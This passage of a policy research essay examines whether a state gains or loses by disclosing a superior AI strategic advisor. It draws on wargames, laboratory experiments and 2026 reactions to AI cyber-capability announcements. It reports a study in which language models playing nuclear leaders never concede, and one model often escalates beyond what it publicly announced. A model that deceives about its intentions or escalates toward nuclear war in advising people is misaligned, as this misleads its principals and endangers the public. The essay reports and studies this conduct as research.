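RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence come closer to the question of superiority, but they lack random assignment. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run at two hours a session. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe one scenario, Two Moonshots, in *Infinite Potential*. Participants who thought the technology would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

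This fits Mueller's view that beliefs about AI matter more than what AI can do. But the participants already held these beliefs before the experiment. People who favour aggressive policies may be quicker to see first-mover advantages. If so, changing their beliefs would do little to change the policies they favour.

### Language models as national leaders

Human players are expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

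On every turn, both models publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

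Claude Sonnet 4 won the most games, eight of its twelve against other models. For actions scored below 200, its announcements matched what it did 84 percent of the time, but for those between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents had a record of earlier turns but did not adjust to this pattern.

GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint, but it still lost all four games without a deadline that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini 3 Flash had predicted a conventional attack, reasoning that GPT-5.2 would be deterred by Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority".

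Payne calls a related finding the superiority paradox. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear strength than its opponents (57 percent against 43) but still lost, because they did not expect it to use its weapons. He concludes that strength is worth little unless opponents believe a player is willing to use it.

That conclusion carries over to the strait only in part. Nuclear superiority helps a state that might use nuclear weapons, whereas better advice would help A in an ordinary naval war, which A would probably fight anyway if B landed on the island. Proof that A's advisors are excellent will therefore deter B only if B believes that A will defend the island, but B doesn't have to believe that A would do something as monstrous as using nuclear weapons.

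Payne also reports that high credibility on both sides sped up escalation, but his evidence for this is thin. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other highly credible, and their game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 did too, but their game lasted the full 40 turns. With one game per model, it is hard to separate the effect of credibility from each model's general tendencies.

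The most important result for the question of disclosure may be that no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Nuclear moves also rarely made an opponent back down. Across 268 nuclear moves, the opponent reduced its level of escalation 25 percent of the time.

Disclosure prevents a war over the strait only if B responds by accepting a smaller share. A player that never accepts less cannot show that benefit, so an experiment with these models would probably make disclosure look useless.

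The game's setting may have caused some of this behaviour. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons that tilted the balance slightly in its favour. They started using nuclear weapons only when Red was instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

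So a change of goal affected these games greatly, while a small shift in strength made little difference. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also do not know whether their results differ from Payne's because of the missing goals or because their models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

The scenario's wording could have influenced the models in Payne's games as well. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, which seems to support Powell's theory of preventive war. But according to one model's reasoning, the scenario had explicitly stated that the opportunity might not come again.

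### What models can tell us about governments

A language model playing a president has no voters, no generals to persuade and no city to lose. It was also trained on a lot of writing about nuclear strategy, and may reproduce how strategists write more than how leaders behave. Payne cites an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. That last weakness is serious here because disclosure is supposed to work by changing what B thinks of its opponent.

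Such games are more informative about the advice leaders might receive. If B's government asks a model like one of Payne's how to respond to a demonstration by A, it may get plans to escalate in return but none to make a concession. Before relying on such a model, B's officials could check whether it ever recommends giving something up, and whether its advice changes when they add a deadline. Newer models may do better on both checks, and repeating the games with them would be fairly inexpensive.

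### Laboratory games about strength and skill

Economists have studied hidden strength in experiments where people play games for money. The games don't involve countries or weapons, but the experimenters know exactly how strong each player is and what each stands to gain.

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* reports the experiment closest to disclosing an advisor advantage. Pairs of players learned each other's cognitive ability scores before playing the same game repeatedly. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Disclosure reduced cooperation because players who learned that they had the higher score became less cooperative.

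Disclosure had a different effect in a game where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes but preferred different ones. When the outcomes were very unequal, disclosure led pairs to settle more often on the one that favoured the higher scorer. This looks rather like B accepting a smaller share of the strait once it knows that A is better advised.

The loss of cooperation is more worrying, but it may not carry over to A. The higher scorers became less cooperative after learning that they were ahead, whereas A may already know that it is ahead before it discloses anything. If A is unsure how large its lead is, a joint test with B could make it greedier, as happened in the laboratory.

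Other experiments test unravelling, the process by which silence comes to reveal weakness. In one by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, players acting as workers could pay to reveal how productive they were. Many did, but fewer than the theory predicts.

In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey tested a game in which similar reasoning should make compromise impossible. Each player privately knows their own strength and chooses to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets the high payoff. The strongest players will fight, so anyone willing to compromise is probably weaker. That makes fighting attractive to the next strongest players, and so on until everyone fights. In the laboratory, however, people often compromised.

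Both results suggest that B may infer less from A's silence than a perfectly rational B would, so A may find it easier to stay ambiguous than the theory implies. The effect could be weaker between governments, which have analysts to work through each step of the reasoning. Better AI advisors might bring B's behavior even closer to what the theory predicts, which in Carrillo and Palfrey's game would mean more fighting.

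Players also choose what to reveal with their rival's reaction in mind. Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, had subjects run competing firms that sometimes received private information about demand. The subjects often revealed only the information that would lead their competitor to act in a way that helped their own firm. B's analysts should expect the same of A, and ask which tests A chose not to show.

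*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) studies negotiations in which players can make claims about their strength but cannot prove them. Two subjects negotiated over a resource, and their privately known strengths determined the payoffs if they failed to agree. They could send messages about their strength either to each other or to a mediator, who then recommended a division. Subjects were more honest with the mediator, as theory predicts, but they did not reach peaceful settlements more often, because even small amounts of lying undid the benefit. An outside evaluator who relies on A's own account of its advisors could have the same problem, so testing the advisors directly should work better.

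### The missing experiment

No published experiment compares disclosed superiority, partial demonstration and ambiguity. Such an experiment is worth running now partly because organisers could create a real advisor advantage instead of describing an imaginary one. They could give the teams playing A a strong current model and the teams playing B an older one, then play the war over the strait many times in advance to measure how often A wins. Suppose A wins 75 percent of these games. The organisers would then randomly assign each new B team to one of the three conditions.

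| Condition | What B's team learns before it acts |
|---|---|
| Disclosed superiority | The organisers certify that A has won this war 75 percent of the time |
| Partial demonstration | B watches A's advisor win a short planning contest in an unfamiliar scenario, with no explanation of its methods |
| Ambiguity | B learns only that A may or may not have a better advisor |

For the ambiguity to be honest, A's advisor must be no better than B's in some of the games. In those games, the organisers could also repeat the CSIS condition by truthfully telling some B teams that the two sides are equal. Comparing these teams with those that learn of A's superiority would separate the effect of knowing how the two sides compare from the effect of learning that they are equal.

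B's team would then propose a division of the strait, and A could accept it or go to war. Before making an offer, B should also be able to attack or spend part of its money on countermeasures, since the main harms of disclosure wouldn't show up in a game without these options. Players would earn more the better their side did.

Both sides should be able to react to each other. Live teams on both sides would allow for misreadings like the one Swaine describes, but they would also make every game different. An AI opponent is a possible compromise. In CSIS's July 2026 exercise *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent like this can respond to players and still follow the same instructions in every game.

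With the payoffs used earlier, the theory predicts that B should make the low offer if it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has a better advisor, so the two sides should fight whenever A does have one. Disclosure should prevent those wars. The organisers could then tell half of the teams in each condition that A's advisor will improve before a second, larger round. If Powell is right, disclosure should lead to more early attacks in that half.

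The experiment would have to be much larger than the CSIS games. To detect a fall from 45 to 25 percent in the share of B teams that end up at war, the organisers would need about 89 teams in each condition by the usual statistical standards, or 267 in total. At three people per team, that is about 800 players, or twice as many with the second round. These numbers exclude the games in which the advisors are equal. Detecting a fall from 60 to 20 percent would take only about 23 teams per condition.

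It would be hard to find 800 experienced officials, and harder to find them in both Washington and Beijing. Language models could help the organisers spot confusing instructions beforehand, but should not replace the players. In a smaller first study, B teams could estimate A's chance of winning before and after the demonstration. If their estimates barely changed, the organisers would know to improve the demonstration before recruiting anyone for the full game.

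## Observation: how rivals have responded to AI capabilities made public

No state is known to have disclosed a decisive AI advisor, but AI companies often announce new capabilities, and in 2026 competitors and governments responded to some of these announcements. It is hard to tell which of their actions the announcements caused, because AI was already improving quickly and most rivals already had plans.

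### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that programmers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a chain of flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control of a Linux machine.

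Anthropic published the model's test scores but did not release the model publicly. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were fixed.

This was close to a partial demonstration, since outsiders could check some of the results but could not examine the model. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software and was not trying to deter anyone, although it did argue that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". An intelligence service could have used the same list of flaws for spying or sabotage. Every repair makes the list less valuable, so Anthropic gave up an advantage that a state might have kept.

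Security fixes can also help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. So a rival may be able to work out what a state knew from how the state's defenders react, even if the state never publishes the details.

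### OpenAI's response

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. It also said it was opening its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this "a direct response" to Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives a different account and does not mention Anthropic. It says that the programme started in February and that the new model was preparation for stronger ones due within months. It also says it is not appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a reply to Anthropic's short list of partners. Anthropic may have influenced the timing and wording of the post more than the work behind it. Ding concludes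 that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", but he might have said that whether or not he was worried.

OpenAI soon had a comparable model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, did so in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference that means very little with so few attempts. AISI published the GPT-5.5 result at the end of April, a little over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

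Anthropic's announcement probably did not cause OpenAI to catch up, because three weeks is very little time to train and test a leading model. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, OpenAI would have caught up just as fast even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Anthropic was also still improving its model. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. This fits Mahnken's advice that disclosure is safer for a state that can quickly make the next advance. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on a well-protected government.

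### The American government's response

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the meeting was meant to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models. This is the clearest case of a disclosure causing a response, although Anthropic had already been talking to officials about the model, so they may have been responding to the same information received earlier.

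A broader response came on 2 June with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, President Trump told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to the strongest models before other trusted partners received them. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the order to new AI models with cyber capabilities. By June those included OpenAI's as well as Anthropic's, so Anthropic's announcement was at most part of the reason.

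Ten days later the government went much further, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

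In the strait example, A is a single actor that decides what to reveal. In this case, a company revealed the capabilities, and its government then tried to restrict the technology. B could easily have taken the attempted restriction as confirmation that the models were weapons.

### China's response

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims about its model's abilities. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, found few people loudly doubting them, even though China had no official access to the model and Anthropic's chief executive is known for his hostility to the Chinese government. The published repairs and the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools among Chinese programmers may have helped persuade them.

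Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried more about Chinese companies being left out. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same software in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. Anthropic's partners could use the model to find and repair the flaws quickly, but Chinese companies had to search on their own. IDC expected this to leave Chinese systems exposed for longer and to widen the technical gap. The announcement therefore alarmed people by showing both what the model could do and who would benefit.

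Over the following months, Chinese organisations and officials reacted in several ways:

- In June ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that security firms and state universities were building up AI agents and training specialists, for attack as well as defence.
- In July officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss locking down access to China's own leading models, according to Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*.
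- By August officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarises. They were drafting sanctions and other penalties for American AI companies, to use if Washington acted first.
- In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

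Chinese officials mentioned the model by name, so the disclosure clearly shaped what they feared, but it is much less clear that it changed what China built. Chinese companies were already racing to match American ones, and the July discussions about restricting access came only weeks after Washington's own restrictions. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who dislikes the race but feels he has "no choice but to join" because other companies would carry on without him, which is a reason to race whatever any one company announces.

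Mythos may also have prompted some diplomacy. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, analysts thought the model might lead the two to discuss an AI hotline or limits on advanced models, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The leaders did discuss AI, and CNAS reports that they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The subject might have come up anyway, since American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in 2024.

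The mood had worsened by August, when Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, published a post accusing Anthropic of having "Contracted the American Disease". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that the post described American proposals for controlling AI as an attempt to make China accept rules that American companies had helped write. B could view an offer of restraint from A with the same suspicion if B has no part in drafting it.

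### The Navier–Stokes rumour

A case in which nobody meant to disclose anything provides better evidence that news of a rival's progress can cause a race. The case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize problem, worth $1 million, asks whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved the problem. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the prize problems, and it set a powerful new model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open ones. The model first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found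 a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Altman explained the motive: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour was exaggerated. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, not Navier–Stokes. The rumour had prompted OpenAI to do more than its rivals had done, and it learned of their actual result only after it had finished, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement.

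Buckmaster, by contrast, believes that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned its attention to outside forces after hearing about his work, according to Scientific American. Live Science reports that hearing the word "forced" alarmed him because almost nobody else he knew of was using that approach. OpenAI replies that it saw none of the pair's work before they published it, that it gave its agents every version of the problem, and that its solution to the Euler problem involves no outside force. But it says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

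On either account, a rumour changed a rival's behaviour within days. OpenAI would presumably have tried its new model on famous problems at some point, so the rumour probably brought the work forward and expanded it without giving OpenAI any new ability. If Buckmaster is right, one word about the method was also enough to show a rival where to look, so revealing a result while hiding the method would be harder than it sounds.

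The episode also suggests that ambiguity is risky, because if A keeps quiet and rumours spread, B may respond to a much larger advantage than A has. But B would struggle to match OpenAI's speed with a strategic advisor, because advice is much harder to check than a proof.

### How Chinese military researchers see American AI

Military researchers match B more closely than mathematicians do. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, published in the New York Times in November 2026. Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces find, follow and destroy China's nuclear missiles. China relies on enough of them surviving a first strike to retaliate.

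Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing also wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They worried about the speed of American decisions, not necessarily their quality. If B believes that A can decide that quickly, B may feel it has to decide faster too, which would leave it less time to discover a false alarm.

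China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It has spread out its forces, built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July. A frightened state would take precautions like these, but AI may have had little to do with them. Analysts spotted the main silo fields in 2021, before the recent surge in AI, and China also has to think about American missile defences and ordinary precision weapons.

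The studies do not show what China's leaders believe, and military researchers have a professional interest in finding new threats. But the United States has not shown anyone an AI system that can reliably locate China's missiles, so the researchers' fear evidently arose without a disclosure. It may come from American papers, speeches and chips, or from their own reasoning. Fearon's argument that such a disarming attack would remain extremely difficult may be correct without reassuring Beijing. If A's advisor cannot find B's missiles, A has some reason to prove this, even if it reveals nothing else.

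B may also treat a company's achievements as the state's. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's capabilities to American state power. Planning in Go resembles strategic advice more than most things AI companies demonstrate, although a Go player, unlike a strategic advisor, sees the whole board and knows all the rules.

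Such links can be misleading. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos as an American weapon. By then, the American government had banned its own agencies from using Anthropic's tools, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic was fighting the ban in court. Even if A's government chose ambiguity, a company's publicity could convince B that the government had an advantage it did not have.

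### How long a disclosed lead lasts

One way to estimate the length of a lead is to compare the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A rival state can use at least the open-weight models.

| Who measured the gap | What they measured | When they reported it | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
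| Epoch AI | An index of many tests | Around the end of May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI figures come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The trend is unclear, because Semafor describes the gap in hacking as closing, whereas Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A lead of four to seven months is a reasonable central estimate, and it overlaps with the six to nine months that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gives for American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

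A's real lead could be longer, because these measurements cover only models that the testers could use, and the leading companies also have unreleased ones. OpenAI described the model that solved Navier–Stokes as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. B would also need time to connect a new model to its intelligence files, test it and persuade its generals to use its advice. And if companies stop selling their best models to the public, rivals can no longer train on those models' answers. The Chinese technology outlet Founder Park made this argument after the Mythos announcement, and predicted that it would become increasingly hard even to find out how the best models solve problems.

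The lead could also be shorter. B's best secret model may be ahead of any open model, and B might steal A's model. OpenAI needed only weeks to come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. A also uses up some of its lead before it discloses anything. If A starts with a six-month lead and spends three months collecting sealed forecasts to prove its skill, only three months remain when B sees the score.

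A lead in months doesn't measure how much better the advice is. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Nobody knows how much an 8-point gap would help A in a war. The decisive advantage in the strait example may therefore require a much larger gap than any of these, or a model that A has adapted to strategy far better than B has adapted its own.

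### Why companies are an imperfect guide to states

The evidence from companies is most useful for judging how rivals copy a revealed capability. If B is a state like China, its AI advisors will probably come from companies much like DeepSeek and Alibaba, and those companies can learn from an American announcement as quickly as OpenAI can.

This observation is much less useful as evidence about war. A company that falls behind can release a new product, lower its prices or hire its rival's staff, and the law forbids it to sabotage the rival's data centre. No court can stop a state from using its army. The stakes are also higher for states. OpenAI could spend a few million dollars on Navier–Stokes, fail, and lose very little, and the second-best AI company can still make a lot of money, but B may not get another chance if it loses the island.

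Companies can also be rivals and partners at once. Google competes with Anthropic but was one of the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview. A seems unlikely to lend its advisor to B's navy in the same way, but A could perhaps share defensive uses of AI to make the rest of its disclosure less alarming.

Companies probably disclose more than a cautious state would, because publicity is good for business, and rivals can dismiss some of these disclosures as advertising. A much smaller claim from a state that had long said nothing might worry its rival more.

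The responses that outsiders can see are also unusually peaceful. Companies want people to notice their new products, and ministers want people to read their published warnings, but a state that responded by hacking a data centre or recruiting an engineer as a spy would try to hide it. Martin notes that cyberattacks had not risen in proportion to the record number of reported software flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether there has been sabotage that nobody has discovered.

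No government is known to have used force in response to Mythos. Powell's theory would predict this even if some leaders were badly frightened, because another American company had nearly matched the model within weeks, so destroying one company's computers would have gained China very little. B would have more to gain from an attack if A alone had the advantage and B expected that advantage to grow.
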